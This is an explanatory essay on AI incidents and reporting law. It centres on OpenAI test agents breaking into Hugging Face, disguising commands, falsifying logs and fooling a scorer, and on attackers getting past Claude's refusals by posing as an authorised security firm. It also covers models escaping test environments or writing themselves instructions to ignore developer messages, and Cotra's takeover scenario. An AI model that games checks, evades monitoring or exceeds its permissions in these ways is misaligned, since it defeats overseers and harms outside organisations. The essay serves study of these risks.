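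The damage was small compared with the access the agents gained. They reached administrator level on several of Hugging Face's computer clusters, but Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that the losses the company had disclosed by late July were several credentials and a limited set of internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models. The agents also did not copy themselves to outside computers. *On the Loose* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that the models kept running on OpenAI's own machines throughout.

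### Escaped agents or an open door

Safety researchers mostly saw the incident as a warning shot. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes him arguing that if nobody can contain a model this capable, much more powerful ones will be worse. In *Going rogue*, Olle Häggström calls the incident the clearest warning shot so far.

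Cotra went further, and wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how close the incident came to a takeover, not how likely a takeover is. She compared it with the cases known six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or opened an answer file. In the new incident, large numbers of agents cooperated on long projects, and in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators saw, an agent had disguised one command as another. Cotra thinks a second jump of this size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The operation could then recruit newer models, weaken the monitoring and gain control as the company handed over more of its work.

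The trend in that argument has only two data points, and the later steps require agents with a lasting aim beyond passing the test, which the investigators did not find. Cotra grants that the agents, which were trying to fool the scorer, made little effort to hide from people. She worries that the same techniques would also work on human reviewers and that the next group of agents may use them that way. If they do, there might be no clear warning.

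Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, rejects this reading. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she says that OpenAI trained agents to hack, gave them an impossible task and put them in an insecure, unmonitored environment. The writer Eryk Salvaggio makes a similar case in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. Of the 898 puzzles, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the puzzles that the agents discussed on the message board. A September analysis in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* also blamed human decisions, and Higgins's *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) cites it with approval.

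OpenAI had plenty of warning, and Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list the chances it missed in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. On 26 May, a team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, another alert showed that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed testing two days later. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that the company then described its own control failure as a feat of its models. Klonick, a law professor, wants mandatory incident reporting and outside audits, but she concedes that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication.

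Much of the argument has been about the word "rogue". Khlaaf and Salvaggio object that it attributes intentions to software. Häggström answers that the danger does not depend on such intentions, and refers to the old thought experiment of an AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys the world in the process, without ever changing its goal. Khlaaf similarly points out that a nuclear reactor can run out of control, as at Chernobyl, without being intelligent. Häggström and Khlaaf therefore both accept that a system can do enormous damage while pursuing the objective that somebody gave it.

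The main disagreement is over whether ordinary precautions would have stopped the agents, and whether they will stop more capable ones. Hobbhahn's argument assumes that OpenAI made a serious attempt at containment. Khlaaf says it did not, because the test environment was connected to a service that could reach the internet, whereas nuclear plants often physically isolate sensitive systems. OpenAI's own figures support her. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that the monitoring it had by August would have alerted staff over a day before the breach.

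So the break-in was probably preventable, and Hobbhahn's question about a model that "cannot be contained" rests on a mistaken premise. This is less reassuring about future models. A hundredfold reduction matters less if companies run a hundred times as many agents, and monitoring relies on agents' written reasoning and logs, where some agents were already experimenting with false entries. The models had also changed. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that, by OpenAI's account, earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up.

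Anthropic's records give some idea of how often this happens. After the Hugging Face disclosure, the company reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations, or about one in 23,500. The rate among runs with internet access was higher, because the internet was supposed to be off and was on only by mistake. The instructions had also told Claude that it was in a simulation, so it was acting partly on false information, which makes the six runs weaker evidence of a tendency to break rules.

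### What information would decide between the readings

The investigators could not determine the causes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was based on six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts from a single week, and it did not assess the safeguards. The investigators used AI models to read the material because there was so much of it, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said afterwards that the AI analysis was often wrong or missed key details (Fortune, *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Khlaaf wants to see the system logs, the training data and the rewards. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt either.

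Training data could explain the most unsettling behaviour. Khlaaf thinks the agents' talk of sacrifice for the collective may imitate hacker forums from the early 2000s. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised messaging came from training in which agents were allowed to cooperate. Both explanations suggest that a company could train the behaviour away, though neither makes it harmless. METR's proposals include searching the training data for similar episodes and retraining models with parts of the data removed, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

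Researchers could run a simpler experiment by repeating the test in a properly sealed copy of the environment and changing one condition at a time. For example, they could remove the unsolvable puzzles or reward agents for reporting that a puzzle seems impossible. If the attacks then stopped, the incident would mainly be a warning about careless testing. If they continued across different tasks, safeguards and training methods, Häggström and Cotra would have a much stronger case. OpenAI's hundredfold result is a start, but it came from changing several conditions at once.

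### Whether anyone heeded the warning

Shah's expectation was fairly accurate. A limited incident came before any catastrophe, and OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training, extending its monitoring and rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill on shutting down AI systems. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general also opened inquiries.

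The incident created nothing like the common knowledge that a fire alarm does. Experts disagreed about what had happened, and months later Higgins was still calling the reaction a panic. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington to show lawmakers a new model, a reporter asked whether Hugging Face had come up. The answer, according to notes reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, was "not really". The warnings inside OpenAI were even less effective, but for a different reason from the one in Latané and Darley's waiting-room experiment. The leaders who handled the alert on 5 July did not understand what another team had seen in May.

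The Hugging Face incident is not a clean test of Yudkowsky's claim, which was about how near advanced AI is. But the response to it does count against the stronger view that nobody will act on any incident short of a disaster. How more capable agents behave under the new safeguards will show whether that response addressed the cause or only the symptom.

### When people use AI to attack

Nobody at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face, but in other incidents people misuse AI deliberately. Those incidents raise a different problem, because the attackers might have succeeded without AI. Anthropic described the best-known case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). A group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies.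 Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The group got round Claude's refusals by pretending to be a security firm carrying out authorised tests.

A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes hindered them by reporting passwords that did not work or by presenting public information as secrets it had discovered.

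Many security researchers were unimpressed. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told the technology site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of the models than everybody else. Kevin Beaumont said the attackers had invented nothing. Others complained that Anthropic had left out the technical traces that would let defenders check its account. Tentler's doubt is harder to justify now that agents have attacked Hugging Face, carrying out some 17,600 actions over four and a half days with nobody directing them. Beaumont's point still stands, but the method matters less than what the attackers gained by using AI.

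The 80% to 90% figure is the AI's share of the labour. If people do only the remaining 10% to 20%, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, but only if staff time was the limit. A state with plenty of hackers may gain little. Khlaaf argues that states have always been able to hack companies on a large scale, and that running agents as OpenAI did costs millions of dollars. Criminals or terrorists without skilled hackers would gain much more, particularly as AI gets cheaper. Strong evidence of catastrophic misuse would therefore be an attack in which amateurs did what previously took a state, or a comparison of similar attackers with and without AI, and Anthropic's report contains neither.

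It also describes spying, which is far less severe than mass death. An attack would have to do something like cut off a large population's power or water for weeks to come close to a catastrophe, and neither this campaign nor the Hugging Face break-in did any physical damage.

In November 2026 the French technology site Clubic reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 newly recorded software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the average flaw has not become more likely to be used in an attack. But if the share was the same in both years, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. The figures do not measure the damage done with each flaw.

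## Whether ordinary harms add up to catastrophe, and what the law makes companies report

Many AI ethics scholars object to reading incident records as clues to a future catastrophe. They think a wrongful arrest or a false accusation of fraud is already the harm to prevent, whatever it suggests about later systems. Another view is that such harms could themselves build up into a catastrophe, in which case the ordinary records would matter more than any warning shot. Lawmakers take a position on this, intentionally or not, when they decide which events companies must report.

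### Harms with names attached

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) opens with harms to individual people. Michigan's MIDAS software wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. A tenant-screening tool gave Davone Jackson a false arrest record, which kept him out of low-income housing. He and his nine-year-old daughter lived in a motel room for nearly a year.

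The team then went through another public catalogue, the AIAAIC repository, and kept 283 of its roughly 800 cases, in which the technology itself had failed. Some products were meant to do something impossible, such as infer criminality from a face. Others had design faults, broke down after release or never did what the vendor advertised. Raji and colleagues argued that regulators need not weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a product that doesn't work, because it has no place on the market. They also called fears of losing control of AI extremely premature, because those fears assume that the industry can make its systems carry out any clearly stated goal.

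That position was reasonable in 2022 but is hard to defend now. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were malfunctioning, because they didn't stay inside the test, and they were also very good at hacking. A system can therefore fail to work as intended and still be too capable.

The argument about causes has held up better. Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared a standard list of AI safety problems with real accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, reporters focused on why the software had failed to identify someone crossing outside a crosswalk. Federal investigators put more weight on Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The driver was looking at a phone, and managers rarely reviewed what their test drivers were doing, although they could.

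Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, applies the same reasoning to "rogue" models. In a remark to WIRED that Moskovitz (2026) quotes, she asks whether a bridge can decide to collapse. When a bridge collapses, people investigate who built it so badly. On this reading, incident records are mainly evidence about companies, and plenty of that evidence already exists.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

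The more contested part of the argument is that companies' warnings of extinction steer regulators toward imaginary scenarios and away from discrimination, surveillance and wage theft. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make this case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Gebru goes further in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) and calls the result regulatory capture, in which executives present their products as superintelligent and then lobby to police themselves. Bender repeated the charge in May, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), and named environmental destruction and labour exploitation among the neglected harms. News-based incident catalogues record both of these harms poorly.

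Bender and Hanna also describe language models as "Magic 8 Balls" that cannot reason. That description is hard to reconcile with what the models now do. But the claim about attention doesn't depend on it, because a company could distract people with a real danger just as well as with an imaginary one.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets the argument out formally. Its main premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy while asking for self-regulation, and turns public debate and legislation toward the future. A second is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present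 harms. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the point about causation is sound.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the most direct test so far. They recruited 10,800 people online in three rounds between February and June 2024, mostly in the United States, with 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was and how large its impact would be, though not every round included all three questions.

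The headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first round and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms did not fall consistently, and people in every group thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

In the second round, however, the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third round found a rise of 0.11, which was indistinguishable from zero. Its published P value implies a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely.

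A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because reading five headlines is not much like following years of news coverage. People can also rate two risks as serious without choosing between them, but legislators have limited time and must choose, as must funders and editors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly says that the result counts against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Hoes herself was cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

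In autumn 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic AI risk, and two weeks later signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to adopt procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. This is a small piece of evidence that concern about catastrophic risk and concern about ordinary harms did not crowd each other out, at least in that session.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

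Part of the disagreement comes from the words "near-term" and "long-term". Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that people use them for four different distinctions: whether the AI systems exist now or are still to come, whether the effects are immediate or lasting, whether the harm is well understood or speculative, and whether it is modest or extreme. An issue can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. A deepfake scam uses existing systems, and its harm is immediate, well understood and modest. If such scams slowly destroyed people's trust in anything they saw or heard, the systems involved would still be existing ones, but the effect would be lasting, uncertain and possibly extreme.

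*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) follows this reasoning and examines how existing systems could worsen dangers that have other sources. For example, recommendation software might spread enough false information to make a pandemic much harder to stop.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh developed the idea furthest in *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025). On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms interact and wear down a society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and rights violations weaken a society, and a major cyberattack then brings it down. She contrasts this with the usual picture of a decisive catastrophe, in which a very advanced AI system takes over or kills everyone in one overwhelming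 event.

The accumulative view changes what an incident record is evidence of. A fraud case has almost nothing to do with takeover on the decisive view, but on the accumulative view it is a small part of the cause of catastrophe, in the way that one year's emissions are part of the cause of climate change. The accumulative view also makes the total number of harms more important than the average. As the chatbot estimates showed, the average conversation about self-harm can become safer while the number of harmful ones grows. The average is useful for judging whether the product improved, but the burden on society depends on the total.

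Whether the harms really accumulate depends on repair as well as on damage. Suppose D is the damage a society has not yet repaired, h is the new harm each year, and r is the share of existing damage that it repairs in a year:

D next year = (1 − r) × D + h

If the new harm each year (h) and the share of damage repaired each year (r) stay constant, total damage (D) levels off at h/r. With 10 units of new harm a year and half the damage repaired, D settles at 20. If the share repaired drops to a tenth, D climbs toward 100, even though no incident has become worse. For harms to compound, the damage has to slow repair or cause further harm.

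The catalogues record part of h and almost nothing about r. AIM stops adding articles to an event after four days, long before anyone could know whether the victims recovered. Better evidence of compounding would be each new wave of fraud doing more damage than an earlier wave of the same size, recovery taking longer each time, or harm spreading between areas, as when people who have seen many fake videos ignore a genuine emergency warning. Ecologists treat slowing recovery as a sign that a lake or forest may be near a tipping point. If the harms are being absorbed, roughly as email survived spam, banks should refund victims and improve their checks, people should grow warier, and losses per attempt should fall.

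Societies have also recovered from wars and epidemics that did far more damage than anything in the AI catalogues. The accumulative hypothesis therefore describes a plausible mechanism, but there isn't much evidence that it is operating. A longer list of incidents won't provide that evidence unless somebody also measures how well societies recover.

### Four reporting duties

Catalogues have relied on the news because hardly anyone was required to report incidents, but new laws are starting to change that. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act does not apply until 2027. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act has covered the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It was originally due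 to apply from August 2026, but it depends on the broader rules for these systems, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of those rules until as late as December 2027.

| | What triggers a report | Who reports | Deadline | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control, or stolen or altered model weights, if harm such as death or injury results; some deception of the developer by a model | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Confidential; the state publishes anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
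| RAISE Act | Nearly the same list | A similar handful of developers | 72 hours | No duty to tell the public |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | No duty to tell the public |
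| AI Act, Article 73 | The same definition | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No duty to tell the public |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Almost nothing in the AIID would qualify. The European definition is far broader and resembles the OECD's definition of a serious incident. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that Article 55 and Article 73 reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them.

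### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

Booth wrote in July that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack, because the state laws apply only above 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That summary omits SB 53's requirement to report certain deception by a model, even if it causes no injury or damage. The requirement applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

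Parts of this fit the incident. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. Some agents disguised commands and experimented with false log entries, but most of them were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from staff. It is even harder to say whether the incident meets the last condition, that it demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. Ajeya Cotra, who thought the incident was more than halfway to a takeover, would presumably say it did, while Heidy Khlaaf, who blames an insecure test environment, would presumably say it did not. The legal duty to report therefore depends on a dispute that the report was supposed to help settle, and the company makes the first judgement.

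The RAISE Act was not yet in force. The version that New York's legislature first passed would have covered a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, said in a post on X that Booth cited that this version would have required disclosure, and he blamed lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the investment firm a16z for the later change to the bill. He is probably right that it would have required disclosure, though OpenAI could still have disputed how much the risk had increased.

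Article 73 would not have applied either, since an agent in a hacking test is not a high-risk system under the Act. Article 55 comes closest to applying. The voluntary code that accompanies it, which OpenAI signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. But the Act still requires that an incident involve one of its listed harms. The theft of credentials and a limited set of internal data might breach data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right, but it would hardly count as serious harm to property. The Act is also aimed at models on the European market, and one of the two models was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

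OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. Under all four rules, a company that preferred silence would have had a respectable argument for it.

### Where to set the threshold

A high threshold has advantages. A small state office can read ten reports a year properly, and a limit of 50 casualties is easier to apply than a word like "serious". Low thresholds can produce reports that nobody uses. American banks, casinos and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. When the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed its members in 2018, the median bank said that investigators had followed up about 4% of its reports. Low thresholds may also lead companies to look less hard for problems, because they must report whatever they find.

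But a threshold based on harm excludes the events most useful for prevention. Nuclear regulators study stuck valves because they are one of the steps that can lead to a meltdown, and regulators would learn very little if they studied only meltdowns. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a developer may see a model help someone with a biological weapon, or find that the model's weights have been stolen, and never learn what happened next. Health authorities deal with a similar problem by requiring countries to report any case of smallpox, even if nobody has died.

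High thresholds also miss harms that accumulate. Gomez and colleagues cite the Grok chatbot, which generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. Each image may count as a moderate harm, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only a "single incident". Similarly, OpenAI has reported possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking in about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, but these cases don't become an incident on any particular day.

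Their own attempt shows how hard it is to write better rules. They designed eight criteria, including one for near misses and one that groups incidents with a common cause, and tried them on ten cases. Five cases qualified for international escalation and two for a lower-level alert. The other three qualified for neither, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the team had chosen as a near miss. The deepfakes and the psychological harms reached only the middle of the severity scale, because it scored each category of harm separately and had no way to add them together.

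Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring continuous harms the way banks monitor fraud. Banks expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. Regulators would similarly respond to an abnormal change in the rate of harm. This would suit the accumulative view much better than event reports do, but companies would first have to measure the same things. OpenAI measures signs of mental illness, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", so their figures can't be added together.

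In 2024, CSET researchers Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase recommended combining high and low thresholds in a hybrid system, with mandatory reports for serious incidents, voluntary reports for lesser events and near misses, and a channel for the public. A 2025 follow-up listed what a mandatory report should contain, including the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical details of the system, the people affected and the circumstances. The hybrid system addresses the complaint about burden fairly well. The voluntary part is weaker, because aviation's equivalent depends on confidentiality and waived penalties, and without similar protections an AI company has little to gain from reporting an embarrassing near miss.

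### What the companies already know

OpenAI set up a voluntary channel for disclosing safety incidents in September. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, with no fixed deadline for complex cases. In one of the first six cases, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including some to ignore messages from the developer. This behavior comes closer to SB 53's deception trigger than most of what happened at Hugging Face. The earliest of the six incidents dates from October 2025, about eleven months before the public heard of it.

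Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done things an outside evaluator would consider problematic. These episodes included escapes from test environments, hijacked websites and attempts to avoid monitoring. By comparison, the AIID has fewer than 2,000 incidents, collected over years from news around the world.

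These totals measure different things. Some of the episodes came from tests where staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour, many of the attempts failed, and most are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies. Mills also notes that the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. In one adversarial experiment, where the task was impossible without escaping, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 episodes.

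The figure supports both sides of the argument about thresholds. Tens of thousands of separate reports would overwhelm a state office, but a threshold of 50 casualties would exclude episodes not known to have harmed anyone, unless they met the deception trigger. Companies could instead submit totals by type of behaviour, with the number of runs and the test conditions, and write full reports only on the worst cases. Regulators would then have the measure of exposure that public catalogues lack, and could see whether escapes were becoming more common per run.

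For full incident reports, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give investigators access on request. Public databases rarely contain an agent's written reasoning, because companies treat it as sensitive. Without that reasoning, an outsider often cannot tell whether an agent misunderstood an instruction or decided to ignore it.
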